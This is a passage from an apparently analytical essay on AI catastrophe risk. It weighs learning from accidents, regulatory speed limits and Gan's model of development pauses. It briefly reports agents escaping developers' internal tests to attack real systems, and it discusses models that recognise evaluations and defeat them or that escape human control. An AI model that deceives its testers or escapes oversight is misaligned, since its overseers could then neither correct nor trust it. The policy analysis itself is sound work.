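Gradual adoption also protects people only if the danger comes from customers using AI. The agents that attacked real systems in 2026 escaped from their developers' internal tests, before any customer was involved. Developers have also been quick to adopt AI for AI research, a highly consequential task. By November 2026, Anthropic expected future models to meet its threshold for automating that work.

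### When the first accident is the last

Learning from accidents works only if people survive them. Suppose a society needs three accidents before it builds adequate safeguards. If each accident has a 1 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, the society has a 97 per cent chance of getting through all three. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has

0.5^3 = 0.125

or one chance in eight. American industry could afford thousands of boiler explosions because each one destroyed at most a factory.

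Much depends on whether AI would fail in small ways before it could fail in a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would, because a system that took instructions too literally would show this in minor jobs, and nobody would then give it control of anything important. They acknowledge that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly by using AI to detect deception and by examining a model's internal workings. That is plausible for models less capable than their examiners, but least reassuring for a model that could recognise the tests and defeat them, which is the case that most worries people who expect a catastrophe.

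Small failures do not guarantee a useful response. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, yet governments have done surprisingly little since to prevent the next pandemic. If AI helped someone make a virus, investigators might never discover its role. Even if they did, governments might respond by building more AI for defence.

In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a huge scale. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a *speculative* risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further observations ruled out a collision. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk, because they see no useful set of past cases and no precise model to base them on. If they are right, the base rates above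 should carry very little weight.

The asteroid comparison leaves out that researchers can learn some of what they want to know about advanced AI only by building it, whereas watching an asteroid does not bring it any closer.

### What can waiting teach?

*Technology Speed Limits* models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody knows which. People may find out by building it or by waiting, though waiting delays any benefits.

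An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of costing 500. Building it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Suppose a year's wait would reveal the truth but reduce the benefits by 5 per cent. Society would then build only if the technology was beneficial, and waiting would be worth

0.9 × 95 = 85.5

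Waiting is worthwhile here because of what people learn during the year. If they learned nothing, waiting would only postpone the original gamble and reduce its value, to 38 if the delay shrank gains and losses alike.

The developer in the model may know more than the regulator. It may also care less about harm to others, or stand to gain more than society does. The proposed remedy is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in.

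The main theorem is that no other policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the developer knows and however strongly it favours risk within the model's assumptions. The developer can go slower than the cap but not faster. If a developer more willing than society to take risks still slows down, it probably has a good reason, so its caution benefits everyone. A second theorem, for a technology with a finite number of levels, shows that of the policies with this guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never later want to replace.

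The model can also include safeguards that people build while they wait. A harmful technology then has some chance of becoming safe in each period, and that chance stays the same or falls as the technology's scale grows. The same kind of speed limit is still best. But the model has only one developer, no rival country and a regulator that can enforce the limit, and it doesn't establish how low the limit should be for AI.

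### When does a pause reduce risk?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts numbers on a harder case, in which a regulator wants to limit both the danger and the delay. A developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. At any moment the *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophe threatens, is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

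where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Going slowly does not reduce the total danger of advancing, which depends on how far the developer goes, and it prolongs the danger of running each model. A slowdown therefore usually helps only if safety research makes good use of the time.

Most of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no stage may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan's limit on danger allows three leading companies a combined 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe a month.

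Without any safety knowledge, the final model would exceed that limit about 57 times over just by running. Researchers would have to halve its hazard almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, or 17.2 months in total. The regulator can allow 30 months, so safety research must be at least

17.2 / 30 ≈ 57 per cent

as productive as assumed. If it is less productive than that, no policy can satisfy both limits.

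Gan then looks for a policy that does satisfy them. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then follows its original path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 per cent, it is unknown whether any policy would work.

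At 69 per cent productivity, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is far better than 75 per cent, but if losing control killed everyone, it would still mean 640 million expected deaths. Under the policy, customers get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service.

The best time to pause depends on how much danger lies ahead. In the simplest version of the model, where development resumes exactly as before, a month's pause reduces the total hazard by about

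m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of running the current model while waiting. At the start of the 18 months, this is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

and it becomes negative after almost 16 months. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little danger remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. A six-week halt by every leading developer at the very start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 71 per cent by the same formula.

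A later pause is sometimes better than an immediate one. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early is useless for later models, the best time to start a 12-month pause is after about nine months. However, waiting lowers the risk only from 30 per cent to 27, and by then the developer may have broken a strict monthly limit.

If safety research achieves nothing, capping the share of computing power used for capability research tightly enough to cause a year's delay raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making developers use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points. An early year-long pause still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. The pause would lower the risk less, or even raise it, if moving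 faster made each step more dangerous, as people who worry about a sudden leap after a pause expect.

Gan calls these numbers judgements, not estimates, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that developers obey the rules and that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. Someone who thinks 75 per cent is far too high can still accept the 57 and 69 per cent thresholds, which stay the same because Gan scales the monthly limit down along with the overall risk. But if a regulator kept the original limit, a lower overall risk would make it easier to meet.

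Better evidence about safety research would reduce the losses from caution. If a regulator could be sure that the research was as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss would need only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and would reduce the value of five years' service by 4.1 per cent instead of 13.
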